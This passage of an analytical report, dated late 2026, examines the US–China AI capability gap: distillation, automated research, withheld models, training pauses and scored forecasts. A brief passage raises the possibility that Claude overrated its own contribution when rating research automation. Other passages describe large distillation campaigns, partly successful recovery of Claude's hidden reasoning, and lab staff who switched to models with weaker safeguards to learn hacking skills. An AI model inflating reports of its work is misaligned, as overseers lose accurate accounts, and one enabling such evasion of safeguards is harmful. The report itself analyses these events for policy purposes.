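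DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.4 mini on nearly all of CAISI's tests. A model trained partly on American models' outputs might well score this way, but so might any model several months behind, because the easier tests hide the difference.

### The accusations

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of training on o1's hidden reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood, who later testified to the committee. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini at about the same time, according to Lawfare.

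Anthropic has published much larger numbers. It first attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab accounted for nearly 29 million more (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, add up to 190 million. The table shows the counts from both of Anthropic's reports, in millions of exchanges.

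| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 | May to July | 1.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 | 23 | May to July | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 12.1 | 14 days in July | 0.86 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July | 0.20 |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April | 0.02 |
| MiniMax | 13 | – | – | – |

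The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the traffic lasted all three months. DeepSeek's rate is the most surprising. Its total in February was so small that Lambert thought it would make a negligible difference to the company's next model. Five months later, DeepSeek was sending more than five times that total every day. It is unclear from the published counts whether the traffic grew that much or Anthropic became better at detecting it.

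Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures, and the accusations support the company's long-standing case for tighter chip controls. Still, Anthropic is in the best position to see who is using Claude, and it says it attributed the traffic to specific labs with high confidence. The bigger problem is that the figures count exchanges, each a request and a reply, and don't measure how much of that text was used to train a model.

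Lambert estimated in Interconnects that each exchange in the February report might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the September total at 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens. According to CyberScoop, the joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. That would fit an average closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange and a September total of 190 billion. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, a good open model, had 20 billion tokens. Even on the low estimate, Chinese labs collected nearly ten times that much, so the amount of text was probably not what held them back.

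Distillation is hard to do well. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers often can't predict.

Most of the exchanges in the September count took place between May and July 2026, after the Chinese labs had released V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max in April. Those exchanges can't explain why the April models trailed by about eight months rather than more, although Kimi K3, released in mid-July, may have benefited from some of them. Anthropic may have missed earlier traffic, and the labs may have used other American models more than Anthropic's.

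Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, outside tests run through those companies' services could have partly measured Claude. Testers can avoid this by running the downloadable versions of the models themselves.

### Chinese documents and Chinese replies

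Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The documents describe researchers collecting answers, code and solutions from American models, companies building software to automate the work, and specialist staff preparing the results for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the results of one expensive query repeatedly.

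The named examples of distillation are fairly modest. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, then nearly two years old, to teach a smaller model how to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

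These papers show that the practice is common and that researchers don't hide it. They are much weaker evidence about the flagship models, because the student models were mostly small and the teacher models were not the latest. They also don't show a government plan to copy American models. Beijing's policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to use American teacher models.

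Chinese responses have mostly been general. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its papers, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about its delayed model.

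Moonshot gave the most specific denial. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that the company denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But a new architecture and training on another model's outputs can both improve the same model, so K3's published design does not rule out distillation.

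### How much of the closeness depends on it?

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. None of them published an estimate of how many months Chinese labs gain from distillation.

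Epoch AI comes closest. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. The formula from the discussion of compute gives a sense of what this is worth. If distillation multiplies a lab's effective compute by three, while American effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag shrinks by

ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months.

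A fivefold gain from distillation would be worth about seven months. Without distillation, the average lag would be 12 to 14 months instead of seven, which is already a wide gap.

This estimate is probably too high. American labs also distil from their own best models, including unreleased ones, so part of the gain is shared by both sides and doesn't narrow the gap. The experiments behind Epoch AI's guess rely heavily on a few tests of skills that are easy to teach. The number of exchanges Anthropic counted also rose more than tenfold between its two reports, while the Chinese lag shortened only a little in the first half of 2026. That comparison is weak evidence, because new data takes months to reach a released model and the American lead in compute may have been growing at the same time.

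A more direct test came when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the change had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times. Before the chip rule threatened a longer delay, Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, a month or two late, and a source blamed the safeguards for only part of that month or two. The safeguards' effect could be larger if GLM-5.5 also turns out weaker than Z.ai intended, or smaller once the company adapts.

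These two pieces of evidence support the range of one to five months. The lower half seems more likely, because the high figure depends on a threefold advantage that American labs do not share. Without distillation, Chinese models would then be about 8 to 12 months behind.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A common argument is that a distiller can never take the lead, because a model that copies another can at best become its equal. This is roughly true of a student that copies every answer, mistakes included. But labs select what they copy. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 30% of the time, and a lab collects ten independent attempts and keeps only the correct ones. The chance of getting at least one correct solution is

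1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

The student can therefore train on correct solutions to nearly all such problems, even though the teacher usually fails on a single attempt. This works only where the lab can reliably check the answers.

Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was at one point better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because it was distilled well from Opus. But Anthropic had far better access to Opus than a Chinese lab has to Claude.

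A lab that surpasses the model it distilled from may still trail the frontier, because the leader trains its next model while the follower learns from its previous one. Epoch AI argues that original innovation is the only catch-up method that gives a lab with less compute a chance of taking the lead, though distillation could bring it close enough to try.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's text. Lambert says that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Chinese labs are evidently good at this kind of training, but it is the part of the process that grows with the number of chips. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, distillation will probably save a smaller share of the total compute.

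### Hidden reasoning and restricted models

American companies have tried to make their models harder to distill. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Google hid Gemini's after initially showing it. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training other models, and Anthropic has built software that looks for requests typical of distillation. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the companies' efforts against misuse as a "mixed success", since every barrier also makes the product less convenient for ordinary customers.

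Hiding the reasoning probably has a limited effect. R1 appeared about four months after the preview of o1, whose reasoning was hidden. Anthropic says that most attempts to recover Claude's hidden reasoning fail but that some have succeeded. Labs can also legally distill the best open-weight models, which show their full reasoning and are now good enough to teach others. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says this weakens the argument that open models depend on Claude or GPT. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text generated by the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects only the closed models' lead over the best open ones, which is a few months.

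Restricting a whole model ought to work better, but the evidence so far is mixed. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic saw Z.ai staff try to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable and give up because of its safeguards. They turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's top model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks in Anthropic's tests, although Mythos Preview had never been available to the general public and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it.

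One company's restrictions are of limited use while its rivals' models remain easier to learn from. Moonshot, for example, turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to The Business Times. The law is unlikely to make up for these limits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models to train competitors, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that copyright and patent law are a poor fit for distillation. It adds that a trade-secret claim is difficult because distillation typically relies only on what a model returns to its users.

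If all the leading American companies restricted access together, China's lag would probably lengthen by more than it has so far. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent labs most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Independent labs have recently built many of the best Chinese models, so even a temporary setback for them could increase China's lag.

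## Could automated research, withheld models or pauses change the gap?

AI models now do much of the routine work of AI research, but they probably don't yet speed it up enough for the American lead to grow by itself. American companies also keep some of their best models from the public, so the real gap is probably a month or two longer than the gap between public models. The 2026 training pauses whose length is known delayed individual labs by a few weeks each. A long industry-wide slowdown could set labs back several months.

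### How strong the feedback has to be

The formula for the lag assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. But a lab can also use its chips to run thousands of copies of its best model as programmers and researchers. Better models may then find better methods, which lead to even better models. If this loop is strong enough, the leader pulls away from a rival with just as many chips and staff.

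Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong it has to be. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency about one for one, since both have roughly tripled each year. Higher efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points per doubling, or 6.5 points for each gain of 2.7 times (one unit on a natural-log scale). Each extra ECI point then raises research effort by some fraction r, because a better model does more of the work. The loop sustains itself if

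1 × 6.5 × r > 1, so r > 0.15.

Each new ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. To see how close labs are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and dates from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, so

r ≈ ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09.

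That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. If a lab found a method that made its training 10% more efficient, the better model would add a further gain of about 5.6%, then 3%, and so on, for a total of about 23% including the original 10%. The loop would roughly double a lead, but the lead would then stop growing unless the lab also kept adding chips or people faster than its rivals.

Even 0.56 is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR, a research group that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would make r about 0.04 and the strength of the loop about 0.28. But these gains are averages over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold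 in six months.

### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on how much of its own research AI does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

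IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. Claude may have overrated its own contribution, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in the share of work it leads seems too large for that to be the only cause.

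The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining steps would limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

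Anthropic's own estimate of the overall effect is fairly modest. In an August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company has an interest in appearing to fall below any threshold that would oblige it to act, and outsiders have little evidence to check its estimate against. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's previous report for relying on a staff survey, since people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot well before AI did all of it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar problem across the field, where nearly all the evidence comes from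 what companies choose to release.

### What faster research would do to the lag

Suppose that AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress at American labs, from 3x a year to 9x, and that none of the speedup reached China. With compute growing 5x a year on both sides, a lag of seven months would grow to about eight and a half months after one year and twelve after two. The lag in months grows slowly because the US frontier is also moving faster, so the same capability gap equals fewer months of US progress. But at the end of the first year, a Chinese lab moving at its own slower pace would already need about twelve months to reach the level American labs had at that point.

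If Chinese labs also doubled their pace, the lag would shrink to about five months in this example. They have capable coding models, so they can automate research too, but they can't run as many copies as US labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly become an advantage in researchers.

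A rough formula from Cunningham and colleagues implies that each copy of a model 8 ECI points better is worth 3 to 11 copies of the weaker one. With nine times the compute as well, American labs would have about 30 to 100 times as much AI labour as Chinese ones. The effect on the gap is limited as long as AI labour is a small part of research. If it makes up a tenth of research spending, this advantage raises total research effort by 40 to 60%, which is worth about two months of lag. If it makes up 30%, the advantage is worth four to six months. Labs don't publish the true share, and today's lag already includes some of the effect.

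These figures assume that automated researchers can always find useful work. They may have to wait for experiments, which need chips, or for people to decide what is worth trying. A shortage of chips for experiments would hurt Chinese labs more. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at the largest scale (about 2.5x a year) than at small scale (1.5x). If new methods work best on big training runs, a Chinese lab gains less from reading about them than an American lab does, and the usual assumption that both countries have equally good methods overstates China's capabilities.

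Faster research might also improve only some skills. AI makes the most progress where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. The US lead could therefore grow on tests of those skills while hardly changing in office work or writing.

### Models the public cannot use

Nearly all measured lags compare released models. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lag is longer than the public one:

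real lag = public lag + US holding time − Chinese holding time.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a withheld model. Vetted organisations got it in April 2026, but Claude Fable 5, a public model with about the same estimated ECI, came out only in June. Counting from Fable 5 would understate the American lead by two months. With a public lag of seven months, adding those two months and subtracting up to one month for Chinese labs to release their finished models would give a real lag of about eight months.

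Restricting models also affects research. Anthropic's staff can use Mythos models to write code and plan experiments, while Chinese labs must rely on their own models or whatever American models they can reach. The longer American companies withhold their best models, the more of the benefit of automated research they keep.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 US export controls briefly took Anthropic's two best models out of public use. On 12 June a Commerce Department letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June,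 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and international users got Fable 5 back the next day.

For nearly three weeks, the public frontier was lower and the public gap with China was smaller, though what Anthropic could build had not changed.

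The legal theory could have longer-lasting effects. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who called this the first use of export controls on access to a running model rather than on chips or model parameters. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that the remote-access bill in Congress implies the department still lacks the power to control remote access. An Anthropic customer has sued, arguing in part that the department exceeded its authority. It is hard to say whether a court would uphold a similar letter.

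The government may not need one. On the day of the second letter, another American developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Compliance Week reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for agencies to see models up to 30 days early. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. If it lasts, American developers will probably hold models longer before release, and lags between public models will become a worse guide to the capability gap.

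China was part of the reason for the directive, though how large a part is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distill it. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking, which gives their argument some support.

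### Chinese models that stay private

Chinese labs hold models back too. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai probably do so only briefly, since they need new models to attract investors. Alibaba and ByteDance are under less pressure to release models and could be using better ones internally. There is little public evidence on this. An unreleased Chinese model as good as the American ones would be hard to rule out, but it would be surprising given how short of chips these companies say they are.

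Some Chinese companies also sell access to their best models without publishing the parameters. Alibaba did this with Qwen3-Max, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 without releasing its parameters. Testers can still pay to use these models, but comparisons that cover only open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is if its best models are closed. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could restrict future models itself, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

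### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

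In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause with no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident in new safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model.

A company's pause shortens the American lead by the full length of the pause only if that company is ahead and no other American lab catches up in the meantime. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in late November, so OpenAI's delays didn't set the public frontier back by their full length. The model OpenAI shelved is missing from public comparisons, but OpenAI can still learn from it.

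### Proposals to slow the frontier

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for a much broader slowdown, with AI companies improving their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement with China.

The table below gives estimates of how many months of progress various delays would cut from the American lead if Chinese labs continued at the same pace. The entry for halved compute is based on effective compute growing 15x a year.

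| What US labs do | Months off the lead in public models | Months off the lead in what labs can build |
|---|---|---|
| One leading lab pauses training for two weeks | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| All give up half their compute | 3 | 3 |
| All stop training for three months | 3 | 3 |
| All progress at half speed for a year | 6 | 6 |
| All hold finished models back six months longer | 6 | 0 |

If US labs worked at half speed for a year, they would lose nearly all of a seven-month lead. That is an upper estimate, because Chinese labs would also slow down as they neared the frontier and had less left to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American labs. Following American labs probably helps China more than distillation alone would, since it also includes copying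 proven methods, buying the same training exercises more cheaply, and spying.

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release might not shrink the real lead, because Chinese labs would get new models to learn from later. This argument seems right for short delays but is less convincing for long ones, since it depends on how well Chinese labs can innovate once they have caught up, and nobody has seen them try.

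Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its compute advantage would remain. He considers several ways this could fail, including export controls breaking down and China pooling its chips while American companies can't pool theirs. Pooling would matter a good deal, since a single project with all of China's chips could have roughly matched OpenAI at the end of 2025.

### The replies

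Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal. There was less agreement on how to carry it out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and refused. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

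Much of the American opposition to an AI slowdown is about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei partly agrees, and Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down without China. In June, Anthropic had made the related argument that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who was in front.

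The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. These aims are compatible in principle, since a larger compute ratio would give American labs more months to spend on safety. But pursuing both makes an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. The article also notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so neither government could easily check whether the other had slowed down.

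IFP proposes a narrower approach in which companies would slow down only if automated research passed set danger thresholds, and would then move compute to serving customers or to safety research. The United States would give up nothing until then, but by that point the feedback loop might be so strong that even a short pause would lose a lot of progress.

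## How have forecasts of the gap fared?

Forecasters who expected Chinese models to stay several months behind have mostly been right, while those who expected parity or a US lead of years have mostly been wrong. Many forecasts can't be scored because they lacked a date or a specific test, or depended on something that never happened.

The table covers forecasts from both countries and a few estimates that people repeated as if they were forecasts. Where a forecaster didn't name a test, the outcome column uses the lag on broad measures such as the ECI. That lag has mostly been four to nine months since R1.

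| Who | When | Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | Apr 2024 | Chinese companies are possibly two years behind | – | Too long |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Jan 2025 | Near-parity in reasoning models will end rapidly | None | Half right |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Jan 2025 | Only the US and its allies will have very powerful AI if China can't get millions of chips | 2026–27 | Condition not met |
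| Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang | Jan 2025 | Export controls take effect late | None | Not visible in models yet |
| Gregory Allen, CSIS | Mar 2025 | A US lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic | None | Right so far |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | The best Chinese lab is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Right |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Beijing starts merging Chinese AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
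| Lennart Heim, RAND | Apr 2025 | Chinese models will likely match American ones | End of 2025 | Wrong on broad measures |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Nov 2025 | China will win the AI race | None | Can't be scored |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Jan 2026 | Chinese models may be only months behind | – | Right, but loose |
| Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), Alibaba | Jan 2026 | Under 20% chance that a Chinese company overtakes OpenAI and Anthropic | 2029–31 | Open |
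| Tang Jie, Z.ai | Jan 2026 | The gap may be widening | – | Right about 2025, then reversed |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | A US lead of 12–24 months if Washington closes loopholes, a few months if not | 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk | Jun 2026 | A Chinese equal of Claude Fable 5 | Q1 2027 | Open |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai | Jun 2026 | The same, but sooner | End of 2026 | Not met on broad measures |

### Forecasts of a lasting or growing lead

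The earliest estimates were the least accurate. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. Tsai's estimate of two years was closer, but Epoch AI has measured no lag longer than 14 months since 2023.

The best-known forecast of a widening gap after R1 was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Of its several claims, the one about hardware has held up best. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected that gap "to grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters. By the end of 2025 the leading American developers had perhaps 10 to 50 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.

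Amodei's forecast that near-parity in reasoning models would be temporary was half right. The lag grew during 2025, from four months for DeepSeek's R1 to eight for its V3.2. But Chinese companies kept making good reasoning models, and more companies began to make them. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined three to five American ones near the frontier. By mid-2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were near it too.

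His description of DeepSeek V3 was a better guide to the later gap than his forecast. He called V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and Chinese models have been roughly that far behind for much of the time since.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. His largest claim was that only the United States and its allies would have it if well-enforced export controls kept China from getting millions of chips. China as a whole did get millions, with estimates from autumn 2026 putting its total at the equivalent of 4.6 to 6 million H100s, including rented ones.

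Part of the reason is that he underestimated smuggling. He argued that people can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. A $40,000 Blackwell chip works out to about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, which puts the total at roughly $10 billion. The estimate's range is wide, from about $5 billion to $26 billion at the same price, but even the low end is well above the $1 billion he thought was easy to hide.

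*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario and does not claim that every step will happen, but it is more specific than most forecasts. In its version of mid-2026, the leading Chinese lab, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American lab, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Both figures were close. CAISI put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, six months behind, and autumn estimates of China's compute range from 9 to 12% of the world total. The scenario's political predictions look less accurate so far. In it, Beijing begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent, but the real Chinese labs still compete with one another, and the start-ups still depend on investors and rented chips.

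Some of the more useful warnings came from Chinese researchers. Alibaba's Lin Junyang told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie said at the same event that the gap might be widening. The ECI gap had indeed widened during 2025, though it narrowed again by July.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had given an earlier and more precise account of the handicap. Heim and Huang quote him saying that his company needed twice the compute to reach the same results, and twice again because it used data less efficiently. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a fourfold handicap is worth

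ln 4 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months.

This leaves out DeepSeek's smaller supply of chips, but it was a good indication of what followed.

### The claim that compute matters late

People who expect the US lead to widen usually say it hasn't yet because export controls work with a delay. Heim and Huang made this argument within days of R1's release. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had acquired its 10,000 A100s (the generation before the H100) before the restrictions. The Foundation for American Innovation added that controls are meant more to limit a country's total training resources than to stop any one project, so a single good model is weak evidence that they have failed.

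Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, gave a different reason why export controls might take time to have their full effect. The largest training clusters grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would raise its power bill and make the engineering much harder. If clusters keep growing, so will this disadvantage, and Heim thought the controls "may eventually bite harder".

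So far the chip data fit this argument, but the model data don't. One reason is that the models of 2025 turned out not to need clusters of 100,000 chips. Heim and Huang had said controls would matter significantly if next-generation models did. At a third of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about an eighth of that, which 13,000 H100s could perform in the same time. Kimi K3's pre-training would have needed about 4,000. (Training in 16-bit numbers would roughly double the last two chip counts.) A Chinese lab could rent that many chips abroad.

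Heim and Huang also warned that their argument assumed export controls work perfectly, "which they don't". In the meantime, compute rental, chip smuggling and distillation all helped Chinese labs.

A predicted late effect can be tested only if it has a date, and there is now enough information to set one. The November 2026 rule lets existing rentals continue until 17 February 2027, and a model takes about five months to go from cluster to release, so the loss of rented compute should begin to show in Chinese models from about July 2027. The first American models trained on gigawatt clusters could appear around the start of 2027. If Chinese models released in late 2027 and 2028 still match American ones after about seven months, it would be fair to conclude that the late effect has not arrived for this generation of clusters either.

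Brookings published the opposite view in January 2025, suggesting that controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Chinese research did shift towards efficiency. But nobody can observe what the same engineers would have done with more chips, and Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot all say the shortage slows them down. Chan thinks controls may speed up the building of a Chinese chip industry in the longer run. He may be right, but he gives no date either.

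### Forecasts that China would catch up

Heim's April 2025 commentary, which RAND republished a few days later, contains one of the few forecasts with a clear deadline. He wrote that China would likely match American models that year. At the start of December, the best American model was nearly 9 ECI points ahead, about three times the gap when R1 came out. He was nearly right on exam questions. Kimi K2 Thinking was about level with GPT-5 on some maths and knowledge tests, though it was far behind on hacking. His claim that parity would not last has not been tested, because parity didn't come.

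Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. Nvidia then issued a softer statement that China was "nanoseconds behind", a figure of speech for a gap that was actually about seven months. Huang was arguing at the time for permission to sell chips to China. Neither remark is specific enough to check as a forecast.

Hassabis made a more careful estimate in January 2026, when he said Chinese models might be only months behind, a remark that 聯合新聞網 repeated in June. They were about seven to nine months behind at the time, so he was right, although "months" could have meant anything from two to eleven.

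Confidence that China was catching up rose again after Kimi K3 launched. On 22 July 2026, a few days after the launch, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. That was true on the Artificial Analysis index, but K3 was still months behind by its provisional ECI score.

The exchange between Musk and Tang began on 18 June 2026 with a post on X about Z.ai's GLM trailing Anthropic's Claude by about seven months. Asked when China would have a rival to Claude Fable 5, Musk replied "probably" the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long", which Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, took to mean before the end of 2026.

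Musk's prediction about China was quite conventional, though newspapers treated it as bold. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so a Chinese equal in the first quarter of 2027 would arrive seven to ten months later. The average lag since 2023 is seven months, so Musk was in effect predicting that the lag would stay the same or grow a little. On scaling01's trend line, the best Chinese models reach about Fable 5's level in March 2027. Tang predicted a lag of under seven months.

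Tang's forecast has little time left to come true. The Chinese model K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard in July, passing Fable 5 on that one test, but it scored about 5 points below Fable 5 on the ECI. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was the obvious candidate to prove Tang right, but it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

### What "matching" means

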